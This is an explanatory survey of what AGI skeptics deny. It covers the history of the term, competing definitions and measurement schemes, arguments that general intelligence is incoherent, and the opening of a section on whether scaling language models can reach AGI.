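# What AGI skeptics deny: the concept, the method, the timeline or the danger

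## What "AGI" means and the four claims its skeptics make

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies have named it as their goal. AGI skeptics doubt at least one of four claims: that the idea is coherent, that current methods can produce AGI, that it will arrive soon, and that highly capable AI could do catastrophic harm. Someone can hold one of these doubts without the others. For example, a skeptic who finds the idea muddled may still fear what the next few AI systems might do.

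The distinction has mattered more since September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other researchers answered that today's systems do not qualify. They include two pioneers of the AGI field whom George Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

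### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper for a talk by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that military production run by advanced AI, or by molecular machines that copy themselves, would make any confrontation between equal rivals unstable, since each would feel pressure to build up first. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), he meant AI systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

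The people who spread the term had not read him. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Who coined the term "AGI"?* is Goertzel's account of the choice, and in it he says he did not love the term but liked the alternatives less. He disliked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the people who built existing systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also conceded that "general" was a problem, because no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

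The new name reflected a disagreement within the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of broad, humanlike machines while building chess programs. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a disparaging label for everyone else's research. Robots kept failing at tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions then dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

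### Five definitions that measure different things

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts only paid work, and how a system does that work does not matter. Deciding whether a system qualifies therefore requires evidence about jobs, which a high exam score does not provide.

For some years OpenAI also had a second definition, because its contract with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences. Once OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's later technology. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had given investors, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate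 the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this test supplemented the charter's wording. Profit is a strange proxy for intelligence because it also depends on competition and marketing. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause.

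Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a third kind of definition in 2023, based on breadth of human-level performance. They graded AI systems by how well they perform, and separately marked each as narrow or general. The lowest level for general systems is "Emerging AGI", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" a performance above every human, according to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Morris's group rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging". They left open, among other things, which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to establish the human scores. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since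 tried to settle some of these questions. They divide cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and propose to compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. On most professional tasks, that is a lower standard than "skilled adults".

François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, after allowing for the knowledge its makers built in, how much experience it has had, and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience to the task. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up playing a game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition the first is far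 more intelligent. Skill is only what intelligence produces, and a developer can also produce it with enough training data. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people solve with ease. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private set, according to Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

The most abstract of the five comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In principle, one would test the agent on every task that a computer could simulate and average its results, giving simpler tasks more weight. Legg and Hutter left limits on resources such as computing time out of the definition, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they called adding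 them "either superfluous, or wrong". A machine that needs a warehouse of hardware therefore scores the same as one that gets the same results with far less. The measure is a continuous scale with no point marked "AGI". Nobody can build the agent with the top score, because no computer could carry out its calculations.

These are different quantities, so one system can meet some definitions and fail others. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those based on ranked levels, profiles like those from intelligence tests, or learning efficiency. The economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that the systems had replaced workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from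 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts should not carry much weight in late 2026, but the disagreement among the definitions does not depend on them.

### Generality, level of ability and superintelligence

Most of these definitions combine how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general although they could barely put a sentence together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI almost entirely by breadth and concludes that it arrived several years ago: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Someone who expects an AGI to be good at its many tasks will find that absurd, even if the two agree on everything the models can and cannot do.

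Breadth also comes in degrees. DeepMind's scheme has only two settings, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, presents the two scales side by side.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They set a bar for superintelligence that few would dispute. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since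 present systems are.

The pioneers of the 2000s expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and then surpass it, but they distinguished AGI from superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Company statements also blur the two. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, warns of a few companies controlling "superintelligence", then promises "truly general AI" for as many people as possible, without defining either term. A skeptic who takes "AGI" to mean superintelligence will deny claims that the other side hasn't made.

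### AI-ethics critics and safety advocates

Much of the argument about AGI is between AI-ethics critics and safety advocates, both of whom are unhappy with how companies build AI. The ethics critics object mainly to present harms, concentrated power and false advertising. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is representative. It argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus about what researchers are trying to build, presents value judgments as technical ones (for example, that economic output is the thing to maximize), and helps to exclude the communities the products will affect. It also complains that interested parties project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to back their calls for more power and resources. "Dystopian" presumably refers to the claims of safety advocates.

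Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one should be a priority. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent computer scientists among them, argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that human-level abilities across a broad range of cognition are likely if recent trends continue. Many safety advocates use "AGI" freely, and critics in the other group often take this as a sign that the advocates believe the industry's advertising.

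Readers can't infer a person's views on the four claims from either label. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to define AGI, and their argument against making it a goal would hold even if very powerful and very dangerous systems were a year away.

### The four claims

Each claim has a weak and a strong version, and the evidence that would refute the strong one often leaves the weak one standing.

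1. (Concept) "General intelligence" or "AGI" does not pick out a coherent or measurable property. On the weak version, people use the word for several different things and have not settled on one. On the strong version no definition could help, because neither people nor machines have any such property. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, takes the strong line: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."
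2. (Method) Scaling current AI methods, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and training, will not produce AGI. The weak version is that scaling needs help from at least one new idea, which developers might add to the systems they already have. The strong version is that those systems are the wrong foundation and something of a different kind will have to replace them.
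3. (Timeline) AGI is far off, usually meaning decades or more. Weakly put, it probably will not arrive in the next twenty years. Strongly put, it is centuries away if it ever comes.
4. (Danger) AI systems capable of catastrophic harm are impossible. That is the strong version. Weaker ones allow that such systems are possible but hold that they are unlikely, or that people could easily control them.

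The first three claims contain the word "AGI", so nobody can assess them without knowing which definition the speaker is using. Scaling might well produce a system that outperforms people at most paid work but still learns new skills very inefficiently. The method claim would then be false by OpenAI's definition and true by Chollet's. The danger claim does not contain the word, so a system that could find and exploit flaws in the computers that run a power grid would be relevant to it even if the system could do nothing else.

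Safety researchers have sorted their opponents' objections along similar lines. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) classes "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" as objections about priorities, and "We can Always just Turn it Off" as a technical objection.

Public debate is less careful. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, a news item about the profit test, reports that many scientists consider AGI "technically impossible or at least something that will not occur for centuries". The second half of that phrase is the strong timeline claim. The first half is harder to place, because some of those scientists may think the concept is incoherent, some that current methods cannot reach AGI, and some that no machine could ever match a brain. The words "or at least" make a delay of centuries the fallback for all of them.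 The article's next sentence describes AGI as "fundamentally a technical term" that use can prove or disprove, which anybody who holds the concept claim would deny.

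## The claim that "general intelligence" is incoherent

People who call AGI a meaningless term make four different arguments. Some point out that nobody agrees on a definition. Some argue that no ability, human or artificial, is really general. Others hold that calling something intelligent is partly a value judgment. A more mathematical group has found that formal definitions depend on an arbitrary choice. Only the argument about ability directly supports the strong version of the concept claim, that no definition could help. The other three could all be correct and a good definition could still exist.

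### Nobody agrees on a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper against treating AGI as the goal of AI research. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals. Two of these, Goal Lottery and Normalized Exclusion, concern incentives and who gets a say, while the other four bear on what "AGI" means.

One problem is the illusion that researchers agree on what they are building. Another, "Supercharging Bad Science", begins when nobody has said what would count as AGI, because no experiment can then refute a claim to have come closer to it. Vague goals also tempt researchers to use a word from psychology for whatever their benchmark measures. One team built a model that could link particular objects with a wider visual context, and presented this as evidence of "imagination".

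Generality Debt takes its name from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. By describing a tool as general, researchers put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, among them doing many predefined tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The remaining trap, presenting value judgments as technical ones, leads to a separate argument discussed below.

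All this supports the weak version of the concept claim but not the strong one, because a word with five meanings may have five clear meanings. Aguilera Briones could test a claim about AGI against rival definitions only because most of them were clear enough to show whether it held. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not say otherwise. They deny that contested words are bad in themselves, and they cite research on privacy according to which disagreement about the word is desirable because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. They also concede that they cannot rule out better accounts of AGI that would avoid the traps. But they argue that the field would still be pursuing one goal when it should have many, and that "intelligence" and "generality" attract too much hype for careful definitions to control. Someone could accept this argument about how to run a research field and still think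 that a particular definition of AGI makes sense.

Vague terms can also be useful. "AGI" helped people who wanted to build broad machines find one another when most of their colleagues worked on narrow ones, and it did not need an exact threshold to do that. The vagueness caused trouble when something came to depend on the threshold, as Microsoft's commercial rights did, because applying contract terms tied to AGI requires a date on which it arrived.

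### No ability is general

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because one discipline has a working definition. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that psychologists who study mental tests have long defined general intelligence, and that the debate about AI has gone on largely without them. Their definition starts with the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, summarizes this shared variation in scores as a single factor, which psychologists call *g*.

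Gopnik's remark that there is no such thing as general intelligence may be a rejection of *g*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects critics' reasons for doubting *g*. Factor analysis shows that a single underlying cause could explain the test results, but it cannot rule out other arrangements of causes that would produce the same pattern. One response is to treat *g* as shorthand for the correlation between test scores and claim nothing about causes. But *g* concerns how people differ from one another and has no bearing on how wide a range of tasks humans can do. It would still show up in test scores even if everyone were hopeless at most conceivable tasks.

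Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticize the width of that range in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who also doubts that language models are the way to human-level AI. They distinguish two things people mean when they call humans general: that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, and that human intelligence can specialize in any task, whether medicine or plumbing. They argue that both meanings define generality by reference to humans and then hold up humans as the model of it.

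Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet programs that are no longer hard to write beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. Evolution equipped humans for walking, seeing and planning, which are difficult for computers, and left them poor at many things that are computationally easy. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive the abilities they lack.

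Chess is a good example of how low the human ceiling is in one activity, but it shows a limit on skill, not breadth. Someone who can learn chess, plumbing and contract law to a useful standard has a broad ability, even if a computer plays chess far better. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can accomplish or quickly learn a wide range of incredible things. Their conclusion that humans are not general follows only if "general" means something close to "unlimited".

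#### The no-free-lunch theorem

Skeptics who make this claim cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that no single learning or search method works best for every problem.

1. Suppose there are three mushrooms, and each is either poisonous or safe. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.
2. A learner finds out about the first two mushrooms and must guess about the third.
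3. Whatever the learner has seen, exactly two of the eight worlds fit it. In one the third mushroom is poisonous, and in the other it is safe.
4. Any guess is therefore right in one of those two worlds and wrong in the other.
5. The learner can see four different things (both poisonous, both safe, or one of each in either order). Over all eight worlds, every learner is therefore right four times.

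A learner that expects the third mushroom to resemble the first two is right in four of the eight possible worlds, as is one that expects the opposite, and no method can do better. Adding more mushrooms makes the list of worlds longer, but each world still pairs with one that differs only in the last mushroom.

The result depends on the last step, which counts all eight worlds equally. With thousands of mushrooms, poison follows no pattern in nearly all the possible worlds. But real mushrooms come in species, and members of a species tend to be alike. Once worlds with that kind of resemblance are treated as more likely, the learner that expects it scores best. The theorem shows that a successful learner must make assumptions that suit its world. Majumdar (2026) draws this conclusion in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that how well a system learns cannot be separated from its built-in biases.

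The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that a learner has to specialize in chess or proteins. A learner can instead assume that similar things usually behave alike, which helps with an enormous number of tasks. The theorem also applies to specialists, so a chess program does no better than anything else when averaged over every possible world.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is about limited resources. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks gives each of them almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a finite set will beat it. This is a fair objection to the idea of a machine that can do literally everything. But for a long, finite list of tasks, the outcome depends on how much the tasks have in common. They cite research showing that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share a structure and harm it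 when they compete for capacity. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But they make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialized part, and they note that some existing models work this way. Someone who sees such a system do both jobs will probably call it general.

#### "General" and "universal"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied to LeCun that "general" need not mean "universal". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither, because even if a brain could in principle compute anything, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is surely true, but the word "general" allows for such limits elsewhere, as when a general hospital treats many conditions and turns some patients away.

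Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they list seven by other people that fail. Four fail for inconsistency, each because it claims to be general but covers less than everything. Deleting the word "general" from those four answers the objection. (OpenAI's wording about "economically valuable work" appears twice, once under OpenAI's name and once under that of Morris's group at DeepMind, with a different fault each time.) Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is mere semantics. They reply that semantics matter when a whole field is choosing its goal, and that treating humans as the model of generality makes the goal too small. That is a reason to prefer a different goal, but the definitions they criticize are still intelligible.

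### "Intelligence" carries values

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, because calling a person healthy describes their body and implies that its condition is good. Similarly, anyone designing a test of intelligence has to choose which behavior is worth having, and the facts alone don't determine that choice.

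They find such choices throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, which leaves out or plays down everything else people do. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, once proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an unfamiliar American home to make coffee, which almost no definition designed for chatbots would require. Morris's group excluded physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that language models already had "the most important parts" of AGI, they implied that arithmetic and factual accuracy, at which those models were poor, were less important.

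A less obvious choice is to treat intelligence purely as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. On that view, a machine that covers the planet in paperclips could be extremely intelligent. If intelligence also includes working out which goals are worth having, the same machine would look rather stupid. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that engineers who adopt the first view will tend to build obedient machines, and that those who adopt the second might build machines that can object to the goals they are given.

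Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that no fact about a machine settles these questions, so a company that announces AGI is partly announcing what it cares about. But a concept that depends on values can still apply to some things and not to others. Doctors disagree at the margins about what health is, but they can still tell that a patient with pneumonia isn't healthy. Once somebody has chosen the tasks, whether a machine can do them is a factual question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say they do not regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw. They want the people who make those assumptions to admit them, and they want more people to help choose them.

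### The formal definitions depend on an arbitrary choice

A purely mathematical definition might seem to avoid all this. In 2007 Legg and Hutter claimed exactly that for theirs, writing in *Universal Intelligence* that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Eight years later Hutter helped to show that it does. The definition is a single equation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

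- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that selects an action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess that pays out for a win would be one.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
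- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment receives. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its weighted results.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because a finite total can't be divided evenly among infinitely many environments. They favored simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial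 Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Some of the results match common sense. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does well in one environment and badly everywhere else. A crude program that remembers which actions have earned rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter could not say how a human would do. They noted, as LeCun does, that much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might turn out to have more universal intelligence than a person.

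#### The reference machine

The trouble is in $K(\mu)$, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to specify a "reference machine", an abstract computer able to run any program. There are infinitely many of these, and each can be thought of as a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment and therefore gets a large weight.

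Mathematicians usually ignore this because a translator lets any such language run the programs of any other, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by no more than the translator's length. That is trivial when compressing a huge file. But the length appears in an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so a translator of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

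Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that any rule of behavior a computer can follow, however stupid, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. For the rule "always press left", they construct a machine that gives most of the weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent presses left and gives no further reward after any other action. A different choice of machine can push AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on the original measure, as close as one likes to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

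These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter concede that the machine they use in another proof is unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considers the proposal to allow only machines for which a short translator exists, and replies that this only moves the arbitrary choice, because somebody must first choose the machine that the translator is for. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, blames the practice of measuring software apart from the body and surroundings in which it runs, and extends the objection to Chollet's measure, which also relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

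#### When the weights matter and when they do not

The same thing happens with three tasks and no computer science. Suppose agents A, B and C all take tests in translating contracts, planning delivery routes and diagnosing engine faults, each marked out of 100. One examiner cares mostly about contracts and weights the tests 60, 20 and 20 percent, while another cares mostly about engines and weights them 20, 20 and 60 percent.

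| Agent | Contracts | Routes | Engines | Score with weights 60/20/20 | Score with weights 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 58 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 85 | 88 | 84 |

With the first set of weights, A beats B by 12 points (A's score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 70). With the second, B beats A by 28. The agents are the same in both cases, so we can't say which is more intelligent until somebody decides what matters.

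C scores higher than A and B on every test, so both examiners rank it first, as would an examiner using any other weights. C's narrowest lead over A is 5 points, on contracts, so its overall lead over A is at least 5 points whatever the weights. Bennett uses a similar idea to compare systems without weights, calling one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and some more.

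Majumdar turns the first half of this example into a theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. It then proves that the same agent can be AGI under one weighting but not under another. The short proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. Majumdar concludes that absolute claims about AGI are undefined, and that forecasts of its arrival are "category errors" unless the forecaster names the tasks.

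The result is correct, though a little less dramatic than it sounds. Another of Majumdar's theorems supposedly shows that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can make an agent stop counting as AGI. In the proof, the change must be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, an agent that fails none still counts until more than 5 percent of the weight has moved. The theorem meant to rule out AGI independent of any weighting also shows when it is possible. It states that an agent's worst average, over all possible weightings, equals its score on its worst single task. An agent that meets the threshold on every task in the family therefore meets it under every weighting.

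One agent can be at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere only if the family of environments is small enough. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when the family includes every environment a computer could simulate, because for any behavior, however foolish, some environment rewards it. So a measure that covers everything needs weights, which someone has to choose. On a limited list of tasks that people care about, one system can beat another outright. This is the best reason to distinguish "general" from "universal".

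Majumdar also proves that no computer program can examine the description of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any nontrivial question about behavior for all programs. It isn't obvious that this carries over to agents with fixed limits on time and memory, which are the kind Majumdar defines. Even if it does, the same theorem applies to "this program never crashes", a coherent property that engineers routinely test for.

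### Measuring breadth anyway

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify generality. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 30 or so authors include Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the idea that scaling is enough, so people who disagree about much else can apparently agree on a definition.

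The design borrows from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists have built up over a century by analyzing the results of mental tests. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers and a co-author of the definition, has listed 16 broad abilities, among them smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the bodily ones and use ten domains, each worth 10 percent. Within each domain they specify narrower tasks and adapt tests made for people. To test long-term memory, for example, an examiner might ask a system to summarize the ending of a draft novel that it read the day before. A total of 100 percent means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

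| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Much of this is open to the objections above, and Hendrycks and colleagues say so. They call their equal weights one of many possible configurations. Their examples are all in English. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. By Majumdar's reasoning, changing the weights can move GPT-5's score anywhere from 0 percent, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100 percent, with all of it on mathematics.

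People may argue about whether GPT-5 deserved 57, but it equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights would rank GPT-4 as more broadly capable.

Even with the weights fixed, the total depends heavily on how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in all the domains together, and compares models under rules that differ in how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Averaging the square roots of GPT-5's ten scores and squaring the result lowers its total from 57 to about 49. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root lowers it to 0, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

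Aguilera Briones raises a more practical problem. Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform when prompted. The question matters because developers can work around a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a developer might feed a model an entire archive with every request because it cannot remember the archive from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a disguised weakness, but an employer who only wants the work done might not care.

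The scores are also getting old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures from the 2025 table, but other measures show that models have improved since. On the research institute Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Nobody can convert those points into Hendrycks's percentages, and the rise does not show whether models would still score zero for memory. Google DeepMind's levels are a coarser measure. According to Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, even the 2025 update of those levels rated existing systems "emerging" and not yet "competent".

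So breadth is measurable, in the sense that two people who accept the same list of tasks can check each other's marking. But measurement can't settle whether the list deserves the name "general intelligence".

### What a defective word leaves open

If all four arguments succeeded completely, "AGI has arrived" and "AGI is thirty years away" would both be defective statements, and anyone making the method claim or the timeline claim would have to restate it in different terms. But machines would be no less capable. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though its score for universal intelligence is close to zero.

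Hendrycks and colleagues make the same separation. Alongside AGI, they define several other kinds of AI that matter for strategy, without mentioning generality. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. They write that either could arrive before or after AGI. Someone who thinks "general intelligence" is nonsense can still judge whether a given system fits one of these descriptions.

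People who reject the concept don't always expect less of machines. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They don't define "useful", but this goal is still much more ambitious than matching a well-educated adult.

Majumdar does try to derive a limit. The paper says it does not argue against progress in AI, but it holds that schemes in which an AI repeatedly improves itself are "ill-posed" if they require the system to certify that its successor is AGI. This conclusion depends entirely on the certification requirement. A system that rewrites its own code doesn't need to know whether the new version is generally intelligent. It needs only some evidence that the new version does better on the tasks at hand, and human developers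 already rely on such evidence when they decide which model to release.

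## The claim that scaling current methods will not produce AGI

Some skeptics argue that scaling current methods cannot produce AGI, however much computing power and data developers have. Others argue only that it will not, given the money, data and ideas available now. The first claim needs an argument that covers every possible system of a given kind, and one working counterexample would refute it. The second claim is a forecast about particular methods. It can be right about those methods and still mislead people about AI if developers later change them.

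In 2020 "scaling" meant, fairly exactly, increasing a language model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. Jared Kaplan and other researchers working with OpenAI had found that these increases make models better at predicting text, smoothly and predictably. OpenAI acted on this with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2. The two best-known arguments that such training must fall short in principle are a thought experiment about an octopus and a mathematical proof.

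### Learning meaning from text alone

The octopus example comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, their paper grew out of a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

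Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding a sentence means working out that intention from the words. A language model, as they use the term, is trained only to predict strings of text. They conclude that it cannot learn meaning, because its training data consists entirely of form, which is only one side of the relation.

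In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

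O manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B used to send in such cases: "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say O must fail here. When they tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

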